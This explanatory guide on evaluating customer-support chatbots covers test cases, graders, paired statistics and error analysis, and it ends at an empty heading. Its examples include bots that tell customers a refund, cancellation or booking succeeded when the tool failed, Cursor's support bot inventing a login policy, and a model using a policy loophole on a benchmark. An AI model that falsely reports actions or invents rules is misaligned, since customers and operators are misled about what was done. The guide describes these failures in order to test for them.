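# Evaluating Customer-Support Bots and Other Open-Ended Chat Applications When User Inputs Are Unknown

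## The chatbot under test and why its inputs cannot be listed in advance

A customer-support chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window on its website. Many now run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing. Evaluating such a bot means measuring how well it serves the people who write to it, ideally before a change reaches them. With older software, a tester could work through the buttons and form fields. A chat window accepts any text, so the company has to judge the bot on conversations that haven't happened yet.

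A hypothetical online shop has a support bot that handles 10,000 conversations a week. About 6,000 concern order status, 2,500 returns and 1,000 billing. The remaining 500 cover anything else, such as a gift card that won't load or whether a kettle will run off a boat's battery. The bot can look up, cancel and refund orders using tools, which are functions in the shop's software that it can trigger. Real deployments can be far larger. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, which has over 100 million users.

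### One conversation

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. Before the model replies, the shop's software searches the help pages, a step called retrieval, and gives the model the returns policy. The policy allows refunds on damaged goods within thirty days of delivery. The bot asks for the order number. She types it, and the bot calls the lookup tool, which finds a 40-euro kettle order delivered six days ago. The bot then calls the refund tool, gets a confirmation, and tells her the money will reach her card within five working days. The shop's payment database now records a 40-euro refund for her order.

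Most of the vocabulary of evaluation fits onto this exchange:

- A *turn* is one message from the customer together with the bot's response to it. The kettle conversation has two.
- A *step* is one decision by the bot, such as a reply, a tool call or a handoff to a person. Here there are four: the question about the order number, the lookup, the refund and the closing reply.
- The *trace* is the complete record of the conversation, including messages, tool calls and retrieved documents.
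- The *outcome* is the state of the world afterwards, in this case the refund in the database.
- A *test case* is an input, or the opening of a conversation, with a rule for deciding whether the bot did well.
- A *grader* is whatever gives the verdict on a test case: code, a language model or a person.

The outcome needs its own name because the messages can be misleading about it. If the refund tool had timed out and the bot had written the same closing sentence anyway, the customer would have been just as satisfied until she checked her card statement. A grader that reads only the messages would pass both versions of the kettle conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may end by telling the user that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

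### Product evaluations and public benchmarks

People use "eval" for two different things. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, separates model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from product evals, which measure whether a particular product does what its makers want. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a benchmark. The guide's example of a product eval checks whether an order-cancellation agent picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond is little help in predicting either, since the benchmark doesn't involve the company's systems.

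τ-bench and its successor τ2-bench come closer, placing an agent in simulated settings such as retail support and airline booking, with a second language model playing the customer. But they still test the agent on somebody else's policies, tools and customers. The shop could use their scores to choose a starting model, but probably not for much more. Its product evaluation has to cover the model, prompt, retrieval, tools and surrounding code together, because a bot built on the best model available can still give wrong answers about returns if its search index holds last year's policy.

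### The quantity to estimate

Write a conversation as $\tau = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_T, a_T)$, where $u_t$ is the customer's message in turn $t$ and $a_t$ is everything the bot does in response, tool calls included. Let $h_{t-1}$ stand for all that happened before turn $t$. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give the probability of a whole conversation as a product, with one factor for the customer and one for the bot in each turn up to the last:

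$$P^{\pi}(\tau)=\underbrace{P(u_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid u_1)}_{\text{first turn}}\times\underbrace{P(u_2\mid h_1)\,\pi(a_2\mid h_1,u_2)}_{\text{second turn}}\times\cdots$$

The factor $\pi$ is the bot: given the history and the latest message, it assigns a probability to each possible response. The factor $P$ is the customers. Now let $s(\tau)$ be the score of a conversation, 1 if the bot did well (judged on the outcome too) and 0 if not. The shop wants to know the average score over the conversations that its customers would really have with this bot:

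$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P^{\pi}}\,[\,s(\tau)\,]$$

The shop owns $\pi$ and can run it as many times as it is willing to pay for. Nobody can write down the distribution $P$, and the shop can only observe samples from it as they arrive.

Rare requests make the samples less informative than their number suggests. Suppose the bot does well in 98% of order-status conversations, 90% of those on returns and billing, and 40% of those in the "anything else" group. Then $J$ is about 0.92. The "anything else" group is only 5% of traffic, but it accounts for 300 of the 770 conversations that fail each week, more than any other group. Tests are also hardest to write for this group, because so many of its requests are one of a kind. A request that turns up once in 10,000 conversations reaches the bot about once a week, and a random sample of 200 conversations will miss it 98% of the time. There are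 ways to estimate how much a sample has missed. Tennenholtz and colleagues give poor coverage of rare scenarios as one reason to look beyond logged data, though they assert the problem without measuring it.

A plain average also counts a clumsy answer and a wrongly cancelled order as equal failures. The shop can correct for this by adding weights to $s$, but it has to choose the weights itself.

$P$ also changes over time. Customers ask about gift receipts in December, a courier strike changes what they mean by "where is my order", and a new product line arrives with its own defects. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, a paper from Meta, Luo and Gao (2026) list changing products and traffic among the conditions that any lasting evaluation must handle. They don't report how fast these changes happen, which a company would need to know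 to decide how often to refresh its tests.

### Why last month's logs are not a sample of next month's conversations

Last month's saved conversations can be used to estimate $J$, but only for the bot that produced them and only for those weeks. The shop wants a test when it changes the bot, and a new $\pi$ changes what customers write from the second turn onwards, because every history $h_{t-1}$ contains the bot's own earlier replies. *AMemGym* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for memory in long conversations, makes this objection to nearly all earlier benchmarks in its field, since their fixed data cannot reflect the consequences of the agent's own actions.

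In the kettle conversation, the customer's second message is just an order number. If the new version of the bot opens by asking whether she would like a refund or a replacement, her logged message no longer answers the question. Luo and Gao describe the same problem with logged replies like "yes" or "that one", which fit only the question that first prompted them.

Support logs can also misrepresent customers in ways that are harder to notice. Tennenholtz and colleagues imagine an annotator who reads old logs and marks some users as "easily frustrated", when the old bot's unhelpful answers had frustrated them. A shop that builds its angry-customer tests from such logs is partly testing how the new bot handles frustration that the old bot caused.

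Statistics does offer a repair, at least in principle. Given the same history, customers behave the same way whichever bot they face, so $P$ cancels when one compares how likely a logged conversation is under the new bot and under the old one:

$$\frac{P^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(\tau)}{P^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_{t-1},u_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_{t-1},u_t)}$$

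Weighting each logged score by this ratio turns an average over old conversations into an estimate for the new bot. This works well when the bot chooses from a few actions. In an example that Tennenholtz and colleagues use to make a related point about simulators, an old agent recommends two items equally often. One sells 80% of the time and the other 20%, so the logs show 50% success. A new agent that always recommends the better item will succeed 80% of the time, and the weights recover this figure because they double the conversations with the better item and drop the others. But a support bot writes free text, and the chance that the new version would produce the old version's replies word for word, turn after turn, is close to zero. Nearly every logged conversation then gets a weight near zero, and the estimate depends on the few with large weights.

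How far apart can two versions drift? Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove an upper limit. Their subject is training dialogue models on fixed logs, but the inequality holds for any two bots $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average difference between the two bots' response probabilities at turn $i$, counting from zero, let $H$ be the number of turns, and let $J$ for the moment be a total of scores given at every turn, none larger than $R_{\max}$. Then

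$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')|\le R_{\max}\,\bigl[\,H\varepsilon_0+(H-1)\,\varepsilon_1+\cdots+2\,\varepsilon_{H-2}+\varepsilon_{H-1}\,\bigr]$$

An early difference counts for more than a late one because it changes every history that follows. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at each turn, the sum in brackets is $\varepsilon H(H+1)/2$, which is $10\varepsilon$ for a four-turn conversation and $36\varepsilon$ for an eight-turn one. This quadratic growth applies when scores are added up over turns. When each conversation gets a single verdict, as in the shop's $J$, the same argument gives the plain sum of the $\varepsilon_i$, so the limit grows in proportion to length. Both are upper limits, and the actual difference in scores may be smaller, since two bots can word everything differently and serve customers equally well.

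Wang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a maths tutor that makes a small mistake in its first turn. The student objects or gets confused, which leads to exchanges that do not appear in logs of expert tutoring. A test set drawn from those logs would not show whether the tutor can recover.

The first message in a conversation has no history, so $P(u_1)$ does not depend on the bot. Last month's logged opening messages are therefore still a fair sample of the openings a new version will receive, provided traffic has not shifted, and leaving aside customers who write in again because the old bot failed them.

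### Why there is usually no single correct answer

Even with a real conversation to evaluate, someone has to define what counts as doing well. Luo and Gao work on agents that serve many merchants, and the standard differs between merchants. "We ship to that address in three days" may be true for one business and false for another, and the evaluator may not have the information to tell which. One merchant may also want the bot to ask for an order number before an email address, while another may want the reverse. A grader therefore needs the specific merchant's facts and rules as well as a general sense of good service.

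Acceptable replies can also differ in wording. "I've sent 40 euros back to your card" and "Your refund is on its way" are both acceptable endings to the kettle conversation. A grader that compared replies with one stored model answer would mark down at least one of them, so each test case uses a rule instead. For the kettle, the rule might require that a 40-euro refund is recorded against that order and that the reply contains no promise the returns policy rules out.

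Such rules can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ2-bench task about booking a flight by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. A real airline might not want its bot to use such a loophole, so the company has to decide what it would accept before it can score the bot.

Applying the rule may also require the whole conversation. When a bot asks again for an order number the customer has already given, each request is fine on its own. Luo and Gao argue that the damage comes from defects like this, which are invisible in any single turn. They also distinguish model failures from gaps in the information the business supplied. If the shop's help pages don't cover boat batteries, a better model will not fix the answer, but adding the missing page could.

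### Two failures on record

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare and later applied for the reduced rate, but Air Canada refused. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

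A simple test could have caught this error. Anyone who wrote one customer question for each rule on the policy page would have arrived at "I've already flown, can I still claim?" The test needs only a single turn and a grader that compares the reply with the page. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model, but the test would be the same.

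In the second, harder case, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices in April 2025. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying that a new login policy was the reason. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that no such policy existed and that Sam was a bot. By the time the company's co-founder apologised and said it was investigating a bug behind the logouts, users were reporting that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

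No list of questions drawn up from Cursor's policies would have included this one, because the logouts were new. A test for invented policies, rather than for a particular topic, could have caught the failure. Testers would ask the bot about a range of plausible problems that its documents don't cover, and fail any reply that states a policy not found in them. The shop can write such cases today. For example, a tester could ask why a discount code stopped working at midnight, when no help page mentions this, and require the bot to admit it doesn't know or hand the customer to a person.

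## Starting with a small and imperfect evaluation

A tester can write the discount-code case in ten minutes, and a first evaluation is mostly a few dozen cases of about that size. In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic reports that teams delay this work because they think they need hundreds of cases, and recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple ones taken from real failures. Waiting makes the job harder because a team can turn product requirements into test cases fairly directly early on, but later has to infer the criteria for success from a live system.

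### Where the first cases come from

The cheapest source is whatever the developers already check by hand before a release. After that come the bug tracker and the support queue, where Anthropic suggests starting with the failures that hurt users most. The shop's first cases might include these:

| Source | The customer wants | The bot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Manual check | To know where her order is | The reply gives the delivery date that the lookup tool returned |
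| Manual check | A refund for a kettle that arrived cracked six days ago | The database holds one 40-euro refund for that order |
| Bug tracker | The same refund, on a day when the refund tool times out | The reply does not claim that the refund went through |
| Support queue | To cancel one of two open orders | The database shows that order as cancelled and the other as open |
| Another company's failure | To know why a discount code stopped working at midnight | The bot admits it doesn't know or hands over to a person |

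Sunday, a lawn-care company with a support bot, sorted its conversations into about 40 topics and found that five or six of them made up most conversations in any season. In *Tame Complexity By Scoping LLM Evals*, the company was advised to get the evaluation right for those few topics before expanding. Following that advice, the shop would start with order status and returns, which make up 85% of its traffic. But at the failure rates assumed earlier, those two groups account for only 370 of the 770 failed conversations each week, so even the first set needs some cases from billing and "anything else".

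### Pass rules and reference solutions

A pass rule meets Anthropic's standard if two experts applying it separately would reach the same verdict. "The bot deals well with a late parcel" doesn't meet it, because one supervisor will look for an apology and another for a delivery date. "The reply gives the delivery date from the lookup tool and promises no compensation" probably does. The shop can test its rules by asking two support staff to mark the same ten replies separately, and can then rewrite any rule they disagree on.

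The bot also needs access to the rules it is graded on. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location. Customers don't state the shop's rules, so a support bot has to get them from its prompt and policy documents. If a test case fails the bot for asking for an email address before an order number, one of those must tell it to ask for the order number first.

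Each case should come with a reference solution, a known response that passes every grader. For the kettle case, this is the lookup, the refund call and a closing sentence. The reference solution shows that the case can be passed and that the graders will pass a correct response. The graders don't compare new replies with it.

When a test case fails on every run out of many, Anthropic advises suspecting a fault in the case before one in the bot. Suppose the test database gives 1 March as the kettle's delivery date. The case works until the thirty-day returns window closes, after which the bot is marked as failing for correctly refusing the refund. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the database, because a refund issued in one run would change what the next run tests.

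### Cases where the bot should hold back

A set that only checks whether the bot does something will favour a bot that always does it. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built evaluations for web search in its Claude.ai chat app. It wrote some queries that should trigger a search, such as one about the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Even with both kinds, the team needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation to get the balance right.

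The shop's equivalent is the handoff to a person. Suppose the shop writes 20 test cases that all require a handoff. A bot that hands over every customer would score 100%, but in live use it would send all 10,000 weekly conversations to the support staff. Adding 20 cases that the bot should handle alone would lower its score to 50%. It also helps to include cases near the boundary, such as damaged items reported on day 29 and day 31. The two sets of cases need separate scores, because a change that fixes five missed handoffs but causes five needless ones leaves the total unchanged.

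### Writing cases before there is any traffic

A shop that hasn't launched its bot has no failures to collect, so it can ask a language model to invent customers' messages. A bare request for test queries tends to produce generic, repetitive ones. The method in hamel.dev's guide decides on the variety first and leaves the wording until later:

1. Choose the dimensions along which messages differ, starting from guesses about where the bot will fail. For a support bot the guide suggests issue, mood and prior context. The shop might pick six issues, three moods (frustrated, neutral, happy) and three contexts (new problem, follow-up, supposedly resolved), which gives 54 combinations.
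2. Write 20 combinations, called tuples, by hand. One could be (damaged item, frustrated, follow-up). Doing this manually teaches the team what its problem looks like.
3. Have a model produce more tuples. It can list every combination and filter out the senseless ones, which keeps the rare cases. Or it can propose tuples directly, which gives more realistic combinations but misses rare ones.
4. In a separate prompt, have the model turn each tuple into a message. The one above might become "third time writing. kettle came smashed, you said refund by monday, its wednesday".
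5. Run the messages through the complete bot and read the traces.

This produces a set of inputs, but somebody still has to write the pass rules. Many tuples also need matching records in the test database. If a message refers to a promised refund and the database contains no earlier conversation, the bot is right to reply that it can't find one. The guide also advises against generating cases for gaps that the team can close immediately. If the prompt never mentions gift cards, the shop should fix the prompt before generating test cases about them.

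Synthetic cases remain useful after launch for testing situations that haven't come up yet. Sunday's customers ask about frost in autumn and about sowing too early in spring, so its team planned to generate the coming season's questions in advance. In October, the shop could likewise generate questions about gift receipts.

### Where synthetic messages mislead

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared invented questions with real ones for a chatbot at a university faculty in Warsaw. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected 322 more by asking 89 students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' averaged 6.8 (e.g. "Session end date?"). For 49% of the students' questions, no single page held the answer, because the questions needed live or personal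 data or were too vague. Every generated question had such a page, since it had been written from one. The mismatch would be worse for the shop, because 60% of its traffic is about order status. Those answers are in the order database, so questions generated from the help pages would rarely cover them.

The difference also affected the choice of search method. On the generated questions, a hybrid search that matched both keywords and meaning put the right page in its top five results 89.6% of the time, against 84.9% for meaning alone. On the 165 student questions that had a right page, the figures were 52.7% and 54.5%. That gap is only three questions, too small to establish what Kucia and Gawlik call an inverted ranking. But hybrid search did lose its advantage on the students' questions, and it was slower, at 2.7 seconds a query instead of 1.6. Students may also write more briefly in a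 survey than they would to a chatbot.

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) used real queries from the live question-answering system of the Danish national encyclopedia to test whether search improves when a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that draft. On synthetic queries cut down to keywords, this step raised the share of queries for which the search found any source by 32.9 percentage points over the best ordinary search. On real queries, it raised the share by 14.2 points. Telling the generator to be brief therefore doesn't remove the problem. The synthetic keywords still drew on a richer vocabulary than people use.

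Asking another model whether the messages look realistic is a weak check. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) had gpt-4o-mini, now an old OpenAI model, write customer messages at points within real telecom support chats. A trained classifier could tell them from the real ones 93% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet when gpt-4o-mini graded the messages, it rated the synthetic ones as more coherent than the real ones (4.87 against 4.30). Small models trained on tens of thousands of real conversations were harder to detect, but a shop without traffic has no conversations to train them on. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared models playing the customer with people on the same tasks and found that the models also tended to be too polite and ask too many questions.

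The tuples can capture some of this with another dimension for the message's form, with values such as "three words" or "no order number". But the content can also surprise a team. Maggie Konstanty, a product manager at the internet group Prosus, gives an example in MLOps Community's *It's 2026, and We're Still Talking Evals* (2026). A team tests its shopping agent by asking for a particular shoe in size 37, and then a real customer wants shoes like LeBron James's.

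Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions from intended users before launch. The shop probably already has these in its support staff's inbox. Synthetic cases can't show how common a failure is, and according to hamel.dev's guide, they are least reliable for specialised documents, high-stakes subjects and languages with little training data.

### What 40 cases can detect

Suppose the shop now has 40 cases and its new prompt scores higher than the old one. The improvement may be luck. The standard error measures how far a result would typically move if the shop drew different cases of the same kind. When two versions with pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ each face their own $n$ cases, the standard error of the difference is

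$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For a rise from 60% to 90% with 40 cases per version, the standard error of the difference is 9.1 percentage points, so the rise is about 3.3 standard errors. Statisticians usually start to take a difference seriously at about two. For a rise from 85% to 90%, the standard error is 7.4 points, so the rise is only 0.7 standard errors. This is why Anthropic advises starting small. Changes made early in a bot's development often have large effects, which a few dozen cases can reveal. Later improvements are smaller and need more cases to detect.

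The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a bot that passes 36 of 40 cases, the formula gives a range of 81% to 99%, while Wilson's method gives 77% to 96%. If the bot passes all 40, the formula shows no uncertainty, while Wilson's method gives a range of 91% to 100%.

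### Comparing two versions on the same cases

In practice the shop would run both versions on the same 40 cases, which allows a sharper comparison. Cases that both versions pass or both fail don't help to decide which is better. That leaves the fixes, where the new version passes and the old one fails, and the breaks, where the reverse happens (the terms appear in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026)). If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability $p$ that fair coins would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With $f$ fixes and a smaller number $b$ of breaks,

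$$p=\frac{2}{2^{\,f+b}}\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{f+b}{k}$$

Suppose a new version fixes 12 cases and breaks 2. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 14 cases would be like a fair coin toss. Fourteen tosses have 16,384 possible sequences, and 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 of them contain two or fewer breaks. Doubling that count to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives $p\approx 0.013$, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. With 3 fixes and 1 break, $p$ is 10/16, or about 0.6, so equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven more often than not. Yet a dashboard could show this second result as a rise from 85% to 90%.

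When five or fewer cases change, no result can reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, since even five fixes with no new failures give a p-value of 0.0625. The exact test is somewhat cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.007 and 0.375 for the two examples, which wouldn't change either conclusion.

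Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 model comparisons on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed fewer cases than the formula for separate samples, by a median factor of 2.15. Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 85% to 90%, and that 7.5% of cases become fixes and 2.5% breaks. By Kotawala's formula, it needs about 306 shared cases. With separate cases, it would need about 683 for each version.

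The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the cases are independent, but the cases in a hastily built set may not be. If 10 of the 12 fixed cases are variants of the cracked-kettle case, one new sentence in the prompt may have fixed all 10, and the evidence is closer to three tosses than to 12.

Bots also vary from run to run. If a bot passes a case half the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it half the time. Eight such cases among the 40 would produce four changes on average even if the bot hadn't changed, as many as in the example with 3 fixes and 1 break. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so running each case several times and averaging the results helps. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was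 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Averaged scores are fractions, so the shop would replace the coin-toss test with the mean and standard error of the case-by-case differences, as Miller recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

This variation is a particular problem for cases collected from failures. A case that fails half the time enters the set after a bad run, and the same bot will pass it on about half of later runs. If the shop counts the original failure as the old version's score, any new version will look like an improvement, so the shop has to rerun the old version alongside the new one. Because the cases were chosen for having failed, the pass rate on the set also doesn't estimate $J$. It could be 50% for a bot that serves 92% of live customers well.

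### Writing tests before features

Anthropic also recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes the evaluation for a planned capability before building it, then works until the bot passes. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the bot should handle an edge case, and writing a test makes them settle the question. When a new model comes out, the team can also run the tests that have a low pass rate today and quickly see whether the new model can do the job.

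In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no." They argue that a language model can fail in endlessly many ways, so a team that writes evaluators in advance will spend its effort on errors it has imagined. They recommend reading traces first to find errors, then writing evaluators for those errors. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) lists writing a rubric before looking at any data as a common mistake. Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints where success is clear beforehand, such as "never mention competitors".

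The two positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic's first 20 to 50 cases come from real failures, which is what Husain and Shankar want. Husain and Shankar also accept generating inputs before launch, provided that somebody reads what the bot does with them. Part of the disagreement is about how much work an evaluator takes. Anthropic is talking mainly about tasks with success criteria, and checking a database for one refund takes little work. Husain and Shankar worry most about language models used as graders, for which hamel.dev's guide calls for 100 to 200 labelled examples per kind of failure, plus weekly maintenance.

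The remaining disagreement is whether people can say what good service is before they have seen the bot at work. Anthropic thinks writing the criteria down early makes them clearer. Husain and Shankar think criteria change as people read outputs, and that a rubric written too soon makes reviewers overlook whatever isn't on it. In their example, a support agent escalates refunds to a person exactly as policy requires, and only someone who reads the conversations notices how frustrating this is for customers.

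Both sides argue from experience, without a controlled comparison. Anthropic's own history is mixed evidence for its advice. It says that its coding agent, Claude Code, began with quick changes based on feedback from users and employees, and that evaluations came later. Konstanty wants tests from the moment a product is conceived, but expects to replace them once real users arrive. Andrew Ng, in *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1*, likewise describes adjusting evaluations frequently as new kinds of errors appear.

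The exception that Husain and Shankar allow seems wider than their example suggests. Suppose the shop plans to let the bot exchange an item for another size. The shop already knows that a successful exchange leaves one replacement order in the database, a return label for the original item and no second charge. Those checks are worth writing before the feature, and they are unlikely to need revision when the first conversations arrive. It is much harder to specify in advance how the bot should tell a customer that the right size is out of stock, so a grader for that can wait until someone has read a few dozen attempts.

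## Reading real conversations to find what goes wrong

The usual method for reading those first few dozen attempts is error analysis, in which a person reads traces, writes down what went wrong and sorts the notes into kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation because it helps a team decide which tests to write. They adapted the procedure from qualitative research, where researchers use it on material such as interviews.

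Many customers don't complain, so waiting for complaints would be less work but would miss failures. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes eight kinds of failure, including "the walkaway", that users of real chatbots give no sign of having noticed. The customer whose refund tool timed out wouldn't have complained either, at least until her card statement arrived.

### Open coding on ten conversations

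Suppose the shop's head of customer support does the reading. She opens each trace with its tool calls and the resulting database records on the same screen, and writes a short note in her own words about anything wrong from the customer's point of view. This is open coding, which uses no preset list of categories. Husain and Shankar suggest starting by noting only the first failure in each trace, because early errors cause later ones. If the bot looks up the wrong order, what it then says about delivery will be wrong too, so one note is enough.

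| Trace | Topic | What happened | Note on the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order status | The customer asks where her order is. The bot gives the delivery date from the lookup tool. | None |
| 2 | Returns | A kettle arrived cracked. The refund tool times out, and the bot says the money is on its way. | Says refunded, no refund in database |
| 3 | Order status | The customer's first message includes her order number. The bot asks for it, then gives the right delivery date. | Asks for number she already gave |
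| 4 | Billing | The customer reports a double charge. The bot says the second charge will vanish in three days, which no help page mentions. | Where does "three days" come from? |
| 5 | Returns | The bot asks for an order number that is already in the chat, then refuses to take back opened headphones under a hygiene rule the shop doesn't have. | Asks for order number again |
| 6 | Order status | The bot says the parcel has shipped. It has no tool for fetching a tracking link. | Shipped, but no tracking link |
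| 7 | Anything else | The customer wants to cancel an order. The cancel tool returns an error, and the bot confirms the cancellation. | Says cancelled, order still open |
| 8 | Anything else | A gift card won't load. The bot says new cards need 24 hours, which no help page mentions, then ignores a request for a person. | Made up a 24-hour wait |
| 9 | Billing | The customer wants a company name on his invoice. The bot asks for an order number he has already typed, then cites a 14-day limit on changes that appears in no help page. | Asks for order number twice |
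| 10 | Returns | The bot refunds a damaged toaster, and the refund is in the database. | None |

The notes describe what the customer got and leave out the cause. hamel.dev's guide recommends this because people who stop to diagnose each problem write worse notes and get through fewer traces. The diagnosis can wait until the team has decided which problems to fix. The guide also recommends recording problems that aren't the model's fault, and gives the missing tracking link in trace 6 as an example. The bot has no way to fetch the link, so changing the prompt won't help, but customers still want one.

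### Axial coding and counting

Next the reviewer groups similar notes, which is called axial coding. Husain and Shankar consider this the most important step. A useful group holds problems that need the same fix. "Refund problems" would be a poor group because it would combine the refund that never ran (trace 2) with the invented hygiene rule (trace 5). The shop could fix the missing refund by making the bot wait for the tool's confirmation, but that wouldn't stop the bot from inventing rules.

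Once the groups exist, the reviewer can go back through the traces and mark every independent failure, including any that came after the first in a trace. Traces 5, 8 and 9 each contain two.

| Kind of failure | Traces where it came first | Traces where it occurs at all |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for information the customer has already given | 3 | 3 |
| States a rule found in no document | 2 | 4 |
| Claims an action that did not happen | 2 | 2 |
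| Gives no tracking link | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores a request for a person | 0 | 1 |

The most common problem is repeated questions in the column that counts first failures, but invented rules in the column that counts every occurrence. The first-failure column also leaves out the ignored request for a person.

The same thing happens in much larger studies. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), one language model classified the wrong answers that it and eleven others had given to maths problems in eleven languages. Half of the wrong answers (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one kind of error, and the software kept whichever kind it tested for first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common kind of error in eleven of the twelve models. Across all possible orders, one kind's share ranged from 26% to 76%. First-failure notes help you read quickly, but the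 right-hand column is safer to report.

Neither column estimates how often anything happens in live traffic. The ten traces are meant to show variety. At the failure rates assumed earlier, ten random conversations would contain fewer than one failure on average. The counts also don't reflect severity. A customer who wrongly believes she has been refunded is worse off than one who has to type her order number twice, so the shop might well start with the two false confirmations.

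The reviewer then keeps reading until new traces neither add kinds of failure nor change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. In the example, new kinds appear in traces 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, but none appear in traces 9 and 10. Two traces without a new kind are too few to justify stopping. Even a long run without one can mislead, because a sample can miss rare failures as easily as rare requests.

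### Sorting by failure instead of by topic

hamel.dev's *How do I approach evaluation when my system handles diverse user queries?* (2025) argues against listing the kinds of questions customers ask and writing tests for each, though this seems natural for the shop, which already knows its traffic by topic. It argues that the same failure often affects several kinds of question. A system that handles dates badly, for example, may fail on both simple lookups and complicated comparisons.

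The ten traces show the same pattern, with invented rules turning up in billing, returns and "anything else". Tests organised by topic would show problems in two of three order-status conversations, two of three returns conversations and all four of the rest, but would give the shop little idea of what to repair. Sorting the notes by failure suggests one instruction (state only rules that appear in the retrieved documents) that could help in four conversations on three topics. The shop can then test for invented rules wherever they might occur.

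*Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1* gives an example that fits Husain and Shankar's point about the endless ways to fail. An agent that processes invoices might misread the due date, the amount, the currency or the address. Looking at a handful of outputs quickly shows which of these mistakes it makes.

But the argument applies only to failures that someone has had a chance to observe. A reviewer who reads no conversations about gift cards has no evidence of whether the bot handles them well. Topics are therefore still useful for choosing which traces to read and for writing test cases about situations that haven't come up yet. The hamel.dev guide itself acknowledges that topic may turn out to be a good way to group failures, once someone has read the traces.

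### Thirty traces by hand, then an agent

Until recently the standard advice was to do all of this by hand. skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for coding agents that dates from March, has the user read each of about 100 traces. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs and edit files, and it can also sort through a folder of traces. Husain and Shankar's version of September 2026 gives it more of the work:

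1. The agent clusters the available traces and draws a varied pool of about 100.
2. A person annotates at least 30 of them without any suggestions from the agent.
3. The agent searches the rest for likely examples of the failures in those notes.
4. The person accepts, rejects or corrects each suggestion, and the two continue until saturation.

The figure of 100 is a rough target, and the hamel.dev guide recommends continuing as long as the reviewer is still learning something. Husain and Shankar have also turned the routine into a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load. According to Husain, the agent revises the list of failures as the notes come in, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks which traces to read next. In the shop's case, a note on trace 4 about an invented three-day rule could lead the agent to look for other time limits that aren't on any help page.

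The pool has to be varied because most conversations go well. At the shop's assumed failure rate of 7.7%, 30 random traces would contain two or three failed conversations, which is too few to group.

#### Why the agent waits

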